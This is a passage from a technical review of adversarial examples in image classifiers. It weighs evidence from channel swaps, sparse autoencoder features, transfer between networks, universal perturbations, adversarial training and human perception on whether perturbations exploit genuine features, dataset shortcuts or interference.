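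Swapping a single channel lowered accuracy by up to 19%. Most of the 560 possible combinations of three channels had little effect when swapped, but the worst lowered accuracy by 98%. In a larger network trained on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, swapping some combinations of 4 of the 32 channels lowered accuracy by more than half. On a simple task with two handwritten digits, nearly half of the 16 channels had to change before accuracy fell seriously.

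This is good evidence that a few channels can cause most of an attack's damage. The large difference between combinations of the same size also serves as the control with random channels. However, the damaging channels tended to have filters with larger weights, which amplify any change in the input. Coppola and Lee suggest that the network may have learned useful but fragile features in these channels, though amplification alone would explain the result equally well.

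With two other attacks, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs, accuracy collapsed only when almost all the channels were swapped. Yet the channel combinations that changed the class scores most were largely the same as for Auto-PGD. Accuracy probably differed because these two attacks look for small perturbations and stop just past the decision boundary, so an image stays on the correct side if even part of the effect is lost. Auto-PGD can go well past the boundary, and a few channels may then be enough. The results of a swap test should therefore include the change in scores as well as the change in labels.

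The experiment covers only the first layer, so it doesn't test the high-layer sharing with the target class. Coppola and Lee also did not run the reverse swap. Their measures don't record which wrong class the network chose. For example, the network might have labeled a clean panda image with three altered channels a "truck" when the full attack produced "monkey".

### Sparse features in CLIP

Stevinson and colleagues ran an exploratory study of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They used existing sparse autoencoders that rewrite each layer's 768 activations in terms of 49,152 features. They then compared 10,000 images with successfully attacked versions (ε = 0.02, about 5/255) and with versions containing random noise.

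An autoencoder trained on ordinary images might fail on adversarial ones or filter out the perturbation. To check, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured ImageNet accuracy:

| Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Original, reconstructed | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
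| Adversarial, reconstructed | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Random noise, reconstructed | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

In the first three layers tested, the reconstruction preserves nearly all correct answers on ordinary images and nearly all errors on adversarial ones. At layer 11, it corrects 11% of the adversarial images but also introduces errors on 14% of the ordinary ones, so the features from that layer are less reliable. The table counts any wrong label as an error, so it doesn't show whether an adversarial image keeps the same wrong label after reconstruction.

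The researchers then plotted how many features each kind of image activated, how strongly, and how many it shared with the original. They present these plots as preliminary and draw no firm conclusion from them. The noise images are a useful control for the effect of disturbing an image, but they rarely change the network's label, so they can't show which feature changes accompany errors in general. The researchers also didn't compare the adversarial images with real images of the wrong class, measure how much the features' directions overlap, or swap individual features. The study shows that sparse autoencoders are usable on adversarial images in most layers, but it provides little evidence about whether the features they find are genuine or the result of interference.

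Swapping individual features would be the natural next step, but the results would need careful interpretation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) found that features in CLIP aren't always activated by the part of the image where they are active. A "monkey face" feature that is active in one corner might depend on pixels elsewhere. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) adds that a change in the predicted class doesn't show which visual property an edited feature represents. It therefore turns the edited activations back into an image so people can see what the edit changed.

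The same caution applies to whole routes. A channel that detects monkey faces, a channel that detects one camera's trace, and an interference weight could all pass both swap tests, because each can cause the network to output the label "monkey".

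## Whether agreement between networks shows that a feature is real

Researchers often test an attack on other networks to judge whether it uses a real feature. An attack transfers when an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. If networks with different designs or starting weights mistake an altered image of a panda for a monkey, the perturbation seems to contain a real feature of monkeys, or at least something in the data that all the networks learned.

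Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features belong to the data distribution, so classifiers trained on independent samples from it will probably learn similar ones. A perturbation that exploits such a feature in one classifier should then work on any other that uses the feature in a similar way. They also predicted that the network designs that learn most from one network's relabelled adversarial images would be the ones that network's attacks fool most often, and their results agreed. But a dataset shortcut would give the same result, because both measurements used the same dataset.

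*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports that two networks share a large part of the directions in which small changes fool them. Their decision boundaries were also close together in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones. Networks with similar boundaries will share adversarial examples whether the similarity comes from genuine features, dataset shortcuts or something else.

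### One perturbation for most images

The most striking cases of transfer come from universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced them in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change the network's label for an image, the method adds the smallest change that would, then brings the total back within the permitted size. It repeats the pass through the set until the perturbation fools the network on enough of the images.

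For each of six networks, a single perturbation was built from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with changes of up to 10 brightness levels allowed. It changed the network's answer on 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images, none of which were used to build it. For one network, GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still fooled the network more than 30% of the time. A perturbation made for one network also changed the answers of the other five on 39% to 74% of images.

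The altered images mostly ended up in a few dominant classes, although the method did not target any class. This could mean that the perturbation contains features of those classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest instead that the dominant classes occupy large regions of the space of images, so pushing an image in any of many directions would move it into one of them.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that adversarial perturbations contain features. They gave a network an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together, and correlated the three lists of 1,000 class scores. To check the method, they first added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary images. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two images. In 96% of those, that image's scores were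 also the more strongly correlated with the sum's scores.

They then added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a randomly chosen photograph. VGG-19's scores for the result followed its scores for the perturbation alone and were almost unrelated to its scores for the photograph. By contrast, perturbations made for a single image acted like noise when shown to the network alone, and worked only when added to that image. So even if universal perturbations are features in their own right, we can't assume the same of the image-specific attacks that most tracing studies used.

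Universal perturbations resemble their target class. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found shapes like dog heads, birds and outlines of cars in them. When they tested random patches separately, the patches that fooled the network most often were also the easiest for people to identify as the target class.

If a "sea lion" perturbation contained real parts of a sea lion, other networks should also report a sea lion, but they rarely do. Zhang and colleagues made such perturbations for five networks and tried each on the other four. The perturbations changed 35% to 83% of the answers, but they often produced "sea lion" only between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design. Between those two, 14% of all images became "sea lion" in one direction and 45% in the other. In the other 18 pairings the figure was never above 1.7%,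 and in 12 of them it was below 0.1%, the rate expected from picking one of 1,000 classes at random.

Park and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets, on ten broad ImageNet classes. A new network reached 74.5% accuracy after learning from ordinary perturbations, but only 23.2% after learning from universal ones. The universal perturbations also transferred less well. Some of the gap in accuracy may arise because a universal perturbation repeats one pattern on many images, so a network can learn only part of what distinguishes a class. Even so, universal perturbations, which look most like their class to people, carry less of what helps a new network recognise it.

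### The same error or a different one

Most measurements of transfer count any wrong answer as a success. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) separated cases where the second network makes the same mistake as the first from cases where it makes a different one. They used three ten-class datasets and only images that all the networks had classified correctly.

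When an adversarial example fooled both networks, they usually made the same mistake, and they did so more often the more similar they were. For untargeted attacks this is weak evidence of shared features, because any network may well mistake an altered image of a cat for a dog. Attacks with randomly chosen target classes are a better test. On CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues made 4,586 targeted adversarial examples that fooled a ResNet-18. VGG-16 still classified 3,910 correctly. It gave the target class for 426 and another wrong class for 250, so the two networks agreed on 63% of the transferred errors. If VGG-16 had picked one of the nine wrong classes at random, they would have agreed on 11%.

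However, the two networks always made some different mistakes. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, a one-step targeted attack caused different mistakes in about 20% of cases, even when the networks had the same design and starting weights. Larger perturbations led both networks to make the same mistake more often, but did not reduce how often they made different ones.

Waseda and colleagues attribute both kinds of mistake to non-robust features. A perturbation might add dog and frog patterns to a cat, and one network may rely more on the dog patterns and the other on the frog ones. To test this, they perturbed each image to fool two networks at once, each towards its own random class, and succeeded on over 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then made two training sets from the same altered images, one labelled with the first network's target and one with the second's. When both attacked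 networks were ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, new networks trained on either set reached 50% to 59% accuracy on real images. One perturbation can therefore carry useful patterns of two classes.

In another pairing, the attack pushed a ResNet-18 toward one class and a VGG-16 toward the other. A new VGG-16 trained on the VGG-16's target labels reached 71.0% accuracy, but a new ResNet-18 trained on the same images and labels reached only 10.2%, no better than guessing. Apparently, patterns that are highly predictive for one architecture can be almost unlearnable for another, so a perturbation that fails to transfer may still contain something useful.

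Attacking several networks together increases agreement. When the attack on the ResNet-18 also had to fool a third network, DenseNet-121, the share of VGG-16's errors that matched the target class rose from 63% to 80%. The attack has to drop whatever only one network responds to, but what the networks share could still be a shortcut. Waseda and colleagues see their results as support for the view that adversarial examples are partly a consequence of shortcuts, and they don't claim that non-robust features explain every transferred error.

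### Transfer from common interference

Networks can also agree because they pack their features in the same way. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the best attack depends on the overlaps between class directions. Their Proposition 2 concerns two networks that differ only by a rotation or reflection $Q$ of the compressed layer:

$$W_e' = Q\,W_e, \qquad w_c' = Q\,w_c, \qquad Q^\top Q = I$$

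Putting these into the formula for the best attack from class $j$ to class $k$ gives

$$(W_e')^\top (w_k' - w_j') = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

so the best attack is the same for both networks. Rotating every class direction in Model B by 90° would change all the activations but none of the angles, and the attack would stay the same. No rotation or reflection turns Model A into Model B, and their best attacks differ.

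In the proposition, $Q$ also cancels when the second network computes its class scores, so the two networks give identical scores for every input. They would therefore share every attack with or without superposition. The proposition does not establish whether common interference causes transfer between networks that are merely similar, which has to be tested by experiment.

Stevinson and colleagues varied only how the evidence for different classes occurred together in the inputs. In the first condition, all the input numbers were independent. In the second, they coupled classes in pairs, so that evidence for one tended to come with evidence for the other. In the third, they arranged the $K$ classes in a circle, and evidence for class $k$ was present with probability

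$$p_k = p_{\text{base}} + A\cos\left(\phi + \frac{2\pi k}{K}\right)$$

with a new random $\phi$ for every input, so that neighbouring classes tended to appear together. They trained ten networks in each condition and compared all 45 pairs. To measure how similarly two networks arrange their classes, they listed the overlaps between all pairs of class directions in each network and correlated the two lists.

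| Correlations in the input | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Pairs of classes | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Circle of classes | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

All three conditions used the same rule for the correct answer, and each input number was evidence for the same class in all three. Transfer therefore rose from 5% to 98% without any input feature becoming more genuine. The independent replication found the same trend, but with different rates for the two correlated conditions.

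The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the arrangement. Correlated inputs may also change how often two classes are nearly tied, and near ties are easy to reverse in any network. A stricter test would compare pairs of networks within one condition, to see whether pairs with more similar arrangements are vulnerable to more of the same attacks.

Image classifiers arrange their classes consistently too. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and compared the overlaps between class directions across runs. The overlaps had a correlation of 0.99 when the bottleneck had two dimensions and 0.80 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100 the correlations were about 0.9. They did not report how well attacks transferred between these classifiers.

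This common structure disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and on a larger collection of 14 million images, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. They explain that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 confuse the same pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, and place them close together. The fine-tuned networks made almost no errors, so no particular classes ended up close together. The shared arrangement therefore depends on what the networks have learned before and is not a fixed property of the classes.

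The fine-tuned networks can also be used to test the interference account. If overlaps between class directions cause transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these networks. But there is some reason to expect them to transfer well. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which studies networks that distinguish real from faked images, reports a strong association between shared pretraining and transfer. Networks with the same pretraining probably remain similar in their earlier layers, even if their last layers differ.

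### Agreement in outputs and agreement in routes

Two networks can also agree on every input and still use different routes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers networks that compute the same function through different internal activations. Any attack on the image that works on one network transfers to the other, but a perturbation added directly to one network's activations will usually fail in the other. Suppose one network adds two channels, $h_1$ and $h_2$, to get its score for "monkey", while another computes $h_1 + h_2$ in a single channel and reads its score from that. An attack that raises the score passes through two channels in the first network and one in the second. Transfer is therefore evidence about the functions that networks compute. Researchers would have to trace the routes in both networks to learn whether the routes match.

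Agreement also depends on how the networks are trained. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even when their designs differed. Transfer followed the same pattern. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that networks trained to resist very small perturbations have features that overlap with those of every ordinary network tested, while no ordinary network overlaps substantially with all the others. Li and colleagues found that attacks also transfer poorly between networks trained for different tasks. If the same images can produce different levels of agreement depending on training, agreement does not directly measure what is in the images.

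Successful transfer rules out a fault found in only one set of weights. Transfer between similar networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19 rules out little more than that, because networks of one design could share a fault. Transfer between very different designs makes a shared fault less likely, but it can't distinguish a genuine feature from a shortcut that all the networks learned from the same dataset, or from interference that the same correlations produced in all of them.

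### What the ensemble score can detect

Crawford and colleagues use a score to tell adversarial bugs from examples that use features. The score is limited because it depends on how four other networks respond, and they learned from the same training images as the attacked one. If one camera took most of the cow pictures, all five networks can learn to associate the trace it leaves in images with cows. A perturbation that adds this trace will then score as high as one that adds the texture of a cow's coat.

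That is consistent with their definition of a data feature as anything that correlates with the data distribution. The score is a reasonable test for faults of one network, but a high score is not evidence that a feature would be predictive on other data distributions.

The score also ignores which class the four networks move towards. If an attack makes the first network call a cat a "dog" and the other four call it a "frog", the score is still high because their outputs have changed a lot. Waseda and colleagues often found different mistakes, so it would be useful to report separately how many high-scoring examples push the other networks to the target class.

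### Networks trained on different data

To separate genuine features from shortcuts, researchers would need networks trained on different datasets for the same classes. They could train several networks on each of two collections of animal photographs from different sources, attack a network from the first group, and test the result on other networks from both groups. The accounts make different predictions:

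| What the perturbation uses | Other networks trained on the same dataset | Networks trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine feature | Often fooled | Often fooled |
| A shortcut of the first dataset | Often fooled | Rarely fooled |
| Common interference | Fooled if they arrange their features alike | Fooled if the two datasets also have similar correlations |
| A fault of one network | Rarely fooled | Rarely fooled |

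Existing studies come close to ruling out shared shortcuts but don't fully do so. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) transferred perturbations between object detectors of the same design trained on different datasets. In one case, a standard measure of detection accuracy fell from 58.7% to 13.1%. But the datasets overlapped, so the detectors could have learned the same shortcuts.

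*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) went further by using networks with no classes in common. The better of its two attacks altered images to make one network classify them as "train". Six other networks, which had no such class, classified an average of 44.8% of these images as "large vehicle". When the target was "boat" instead, the figure was 6.3%. The perturbations seem to have carried something that trains share with other large vehicles, which is evidence for real features. But both sets of classes came from ImageNet, where pictures of trains and large vehicles may also share backgrounds and other peculiarities of the dataset.

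*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* varied the detectors' training data, pretraining and design. A shared design mattered more for transfer with one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more with another. Each configuration was trained only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

People also learned to see without ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that some perturbations that fool networks also mislead people who have little time to look. A pattern that misleads both is unlikely to be peculiar to one dataset, but the result may not extend to fainter perturbations that have no effect on people.

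A full comparison would have to exclude shared pretraining, which could give both groups of networks the same shortcuts. It should count only errors in which the second network predicts the target class, since universal perturbations disrupt many networks without making them predict the same class. The two training datasets must also contain different shortcuts, because networks trained on two sets of photos of cows in meadows would both associate grass with cows.

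Even then, transfer across datasets could come from interference between overlapping feature directions if the same classes resemble each other in both datasets. Researchers could check for this by also testing the attack on networks wide enough to keep their features apart. If those networks still predict the target class, interference is a less likely explanation.

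## Whether robust features are the genuine ones

Robustness is easier to test than genuineness, but the two can differ. A robust feature can be a shortcut, and people seem to respond slightly to some of the faint non-robust patterns that fool networks. When Li and colleagues compare training methods, they more or less treat robust features as meaningful and non-robust features as spurious. If that were right, nearly everything that a perturbation of 8/255 adds to a route would be spurious, because such a perturbation can barely change a robust feature.

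### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Adversarial training makes a network rely more on robust features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that it often makes the network rely more on shortcuts too. If robust features were the genuine ones, the network should rely less on shortcuts after adversarial training.

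Their explanation starts with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from a list of features $X$ with weights $\theta$. Core features determine $Y$, while spurious features are only correlated with the core ones. If an attack can change the features by any $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$, the worst squared error is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(\,|Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\,\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1$$

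Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights, and the type of attack determines how it measures their size. When the attack limits the perturbation's length ($p = 2$), the penalty depends on the length of the weight vector. Suppose a core feature predicts $Y$ with a weight of 1, and a spurious feature nearly always has the same value as the core feature. Giving each a weight of 0.5 leaves the predictions almost unchanged but shortens the weight vector from 1 to 0.71. The attack can then shift the prediction by 29% less, so using the spurious feature makes the model more robust even though the core feature is enough to predict $Y$.

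When the limit applies to each feature separately, as a limit of 8/255 per pixel value does, the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 with or without the split, so using the spurious feature does not reduce the penalty unless its values are larger than the other feature's. If they are three times as large, the spurious feature needs only a third of the weight for the same effect, and an equal split lowers the sum to 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67.

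The derivation assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input and that training data are unlimited. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 networks. Half were trained against attacks with a limit on the perturbation's total length and half against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value, at five strengths each.

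The ImageNet-9 benchmark pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from other pictures of the same class or from pictures chosen at random. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks trained against length-limited attacks had a larger difference than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained against per-pixel attacks did. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% for one ResNet-50 trained against length-limited attacks, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

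A second benchmark, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with photographs of places. In 95% of its training pictures, land birds appear over land and water birds over water. The researchers trained a new last layer for each network on these pictures, then compared the network's accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Mismatched backgrounds lowered accuracy more for all ten length-trained networks and six of the ten per-pixel networks than for the ordinary ones.

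Low accuracy could explain part of this. The ResNet-50 that lost 18.9% classifies only 56% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the standard network, and a network that recognises objects less well may rely more on their surroundings. Comparing it with an ordinary network of equal accuracy would settle this. The researchers found that accuracy on noisy and blurred images fell only in proportion to ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of household objects that people photographed at home, fell by more. ObjectNet varies the object's rotation and the viewpoint as well as the background, so it does not isolate the effect of the background.

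The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore fairly strong for length-limited attacks and mixed for per-pixel ones. In a few cases, per-pixel training seemed to reduce that reliance, which the theory does not explain. But a background, such as the grass behind the cows, can be a robust shortcut however the network is trained.

### Where attacks act in the image

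*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) seems to support the opposite view, that adversarially trained networks attend mainly to the object. It treats the altered pixels as players in a game, whose reward is how far they move the scores from the true class towards the target class. A pixel's share of the reward is its Shapley value, the average amount that the pixel adds across all the groups of other pixels it could join. If a group of pixels $S$ earns a share $\phi_S$ when it acts as one player, and its members earn $\phi_i$ when they act separately, their interaction is

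$$I(S) = \phi_S - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

The method merges neighbouring pixels with strong interactions into components. It counts a component as foreground if more of its pixels lie on the object than on the background. The table shows the share of foreground components for bird photographs and for Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects.

| Images and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
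|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary training | 63.8% | 69.0% | 62.6% |
| Birds, adversarial training | 80.8% | 78.6% | 84.9% |
| Pascal VOC, ordinary training | 55.6% | 66.2% | 60.8% |
| Pascal VOC, adversarial training | 90.4% | 85.7% | 89.2% |

The two findings can both be true, because they concern different changes to an image. Moayeri and colleagues replaced the whole background, while an attack can change it only slightly. Suppose a network relies heavily on a meadow to recognise cows. A small perturbation can change the meadow only a little, so altering the cow is more effective. The perturbation would then fall on the foreground even though the network depends on the background.

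The images also differed, because the 2021 experiments trained and tested networks on pictures cropped to the object's bounding box, which left little background to learn from. Nobody seems to have made both measurements on the same networks with whole photographs. Until someone does, the position of a perturbation is poor evidence about what a route depends on. Even on the object, the components did not match recognisable parts. In a picture of a girl, one component covered her neck, her hair and other regions with no clear meaning.

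### Datasets built from robust features

If vulnerability came only from non-robust features in the data, removing those features should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They altered randomly chosen training images until each one produced nearly the same last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network as another image did. They then gave each altered image the other image's label and trained a new network normally on the altered set. The method assumes that matching activations leaves all other features unrelated to the new labels, which the researchers could not check directly.

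Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured accuracy under attack at larger perturbation sizes. They included the companion dataset, which uses an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
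| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At 3/255, the robust dataset raises accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% without adversarial training. At 8/255 the benefit almost disappears, while adversarial training still gives 61.6%. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar gap in the original experiment, where accuracy under perturbations of length 0.5 was 21.9% with the robust dataset and 70.9% with adversarial training.

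They traced part of the gap to the constructed images. When attacked with perturbations of length 0.25, the network trained on a version of the dataset that started from random noise correctly classified 77.3% of its training images, 62.5% of new images built the same way, and 48.3% of ordinary test images. So the network had overfitted somewhat, and some of its robustness did not carry over from constructed images to real ones.

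### Two explanations of the gap

Li and colleagues conclude that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. They tested networks with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to resist than projected gradient descent alone. At ε = 4/255, a network trained with labels on a robust dataset classified 12.4% of attacked images correctly. When they built a robust dataset from a different source network and trained on it with their four methods, the lowest accuracy on attacked images was 0.23%. They think part of the vulnerability comes from the network and how it is trained, so cleaning the data cannot remove it.

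This figure depends heavily on the details of training. When Li and colleagues left out the random flips and crops usually used in training, the 12.4% fell to 4.3%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 81.8% to 77.8%. A low figure from one training method therefore does not set an upper limit on what a robust dataset can achieve.

Crawford and colleagues first considered a similar explanation, that the network had learned only robust features but still had adversarial bugs, which the robust dataset does nothing to prevent. If bugs caused the gap, most successful attacks should barely affect other networks trained in the same way. But the share of successful attacks with an ensemble score below 0.05 was 27.8% at 3/255 and only 6.4% at 8/255, where the gap is about 60 points. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 therefore changed something that the other networks had learned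 too.

They therefore argue that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. As a further check, they used this network to build another dataset in the same way. If the network relied on robust features, the new pictures should have looked like their labelled classes, but they still looked like their starting images, as pictures built from an ordinary network do.

The suggested reason is that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network learns from it. If robust features consist partly of non-robust ones, a picture that clearly shows a dog's head also contains the fine texture of its nose, and a network given ordinary training can learn to use the texture without the head.

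The low share of bugs at 8/255 favours this explanation over one based on faults of a single network, but it does not establish where the returning features came from. The gradient steps that build the dataset could leave a faint trace correlated with the label, and all the networks trained on the dataset could learn it. The score would then be high even though the trace is a shortcut in the constructed images and not a feature of real dogs. The drop in robustness between constructed and real images makes this possibility worth testing, for example by scoring the same attacks with networks trained on the original photographs.

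Both groups agree that filtering a dataset cannot replace adversarial training. The training images therefore do not determine what a channel in a route detects. Even if every training image was built from robust features, a channel for dogs may respond to the shape of a head or to texture that varies by a few brightness levels.

### Whether people perceive the faint patterns

People don't learn to see from a single image dataset, so a perturbation that shifts their judgments in the same direction as a network's probably reflects more than a quirk of the network's training data.

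In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people on images altered to fool ten ImageNet networks at once. Most of the networks differed in design or training, and each had an added layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture as the human eye does. Participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and then chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, four times the common limit of 8.

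The control images had the same perturbation added upside down, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. This inverted perturbation changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two further test networks. In the cat and dog trials, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on unaltered ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on the control images.

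A lower score could simply mean that the perturbation hid important details. The researchers therefore showed participants pictures that belonged to neither class, such as an airplane altered towards "dog", and asked them to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, which is better evidence that the perturbation contained something people associate with that class.

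People can use shortcuts too, and the researchers in this study took a precaution against it. They removed pictures with large green lawns from the cat and dog trials because nearly all of them showed dogs. A participant who noticed this could have answered "dog" without seeing the animal.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) instead asked people to anticipate how a machine would label an image. The images included collages of features, patterns like television static, handwritten digits, photographs and 3D objects. People reliably agreed with the machine across all these kinds, which the researchers take as a sign that people and machines use some of the same features.

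Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, dispute this. They found that the agreement was weak and varied widely across participants and images. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses, with participants matching a superficial feature such as colour to one of the few labels available. Once they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement dropped to near chance. Many of the images were also obviously altered or wholly artificial, so even strong agreement would be little evidence about perturbations too faint to notice.

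Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, come closest to testing those. Their first experiment has the same task and numbers of participants as the one by Elsayed and colleagues, and probably uses the same data, so it should not count as a replication. Errors in that experiment were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control. In a version with no time limit, people still made more errors on the adversarial images, 13.5% against 8.9%, which suggests that the large perturbations hid some details.

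Three further experiments, each with almost 400 participants, used changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the most convincing design, one version of an omelette picture might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat in some trials and more like a truck in others. If they merely preferred the clearer picture, they would pick the same one for both questions.

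Participants chose the version that the networks favoured on about 53% to 57% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effect was reliable even with a perturbation of 2 brightness levels, where participants in the cat-and-truck design agreed with the networks on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in the attack agreed on 85.3%. If choices not decided by the perturbation split evenly, these rates would mean that it decided only 4% of the participants' choices and about 71% of the network's.

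So people have some sensitivity to the faint patterns, but this doesn't establish that they perceive non-robust features. A perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly, as Goh showed by measuring leakage, and a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures is a sensitive test for such a shift. A further experiment gives this reading some support, because participants preferred perturbations from networks that rely more on shape, and those perturbations contained more evidence of edges. However, the correlation between edge strength and preference across pairs of pictures was only 0.16, so edges explain little of the choice.

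Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities of natural images. If so, some of what an attack adds to an image is genuine. But the attacks in these experiments had to fool several networks at once, which removes much of what only one network responds to, so the results may not apply to the single-network attacks in most tracing studies. A pattern that has no effect on people could also still be genuine, since a medical scan can contain a reliable sign of disease that no doctor has learned to see.

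### Artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) that some predictive patterns are artefacts, which arise when the world interacts with the system that records or processes it. These patterns are neither features of the objects in a picture nor mere noise. For example, the bright spots in a lens flare are not objects in the scene, but they depend on where the sun is. Someone who knows how lenses produce flares can use the spots to work out the sun's position, though other viewers may mistake them for objects.

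On this view, relying on an artefact is legitimate only if we understand how it arises and when it stops being informative. Discarding all artefacts could lose useful information, but using them without that understanding is risky. We can't gain it from a high score on test images from the same source, because those images came through the same cameras and processing.

Two hypothetical artefacts in zebra photographs illustrate the difference between genuine features and shortcuts. When a digital camera photographs fine stripes, its sensor grid can produce broad bands that are not on the animal. Because the stripes cause these bands, a network could use them to recognise zebras in pictures from many cameras, though only at certain distances and resolutions. If one camera took all the zebra pictures in a collection, a faint trace it left in them would predict "zebra" equally well there but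 fail in any other collection. Although only the bands depend on the zebra, a small perturbation might imitate either artefact.

Researchers could test whether the channel on the shared route detects the bands or the trace by photographing the same animals with several cameras and at several distances, then recording when the channel responds. If it detects the bands, its response should change with distance in a way that can be predicted from the camera's optics. If it detects the trace, it should respond to any photo from the camera that leaves it, including one of an empty field.
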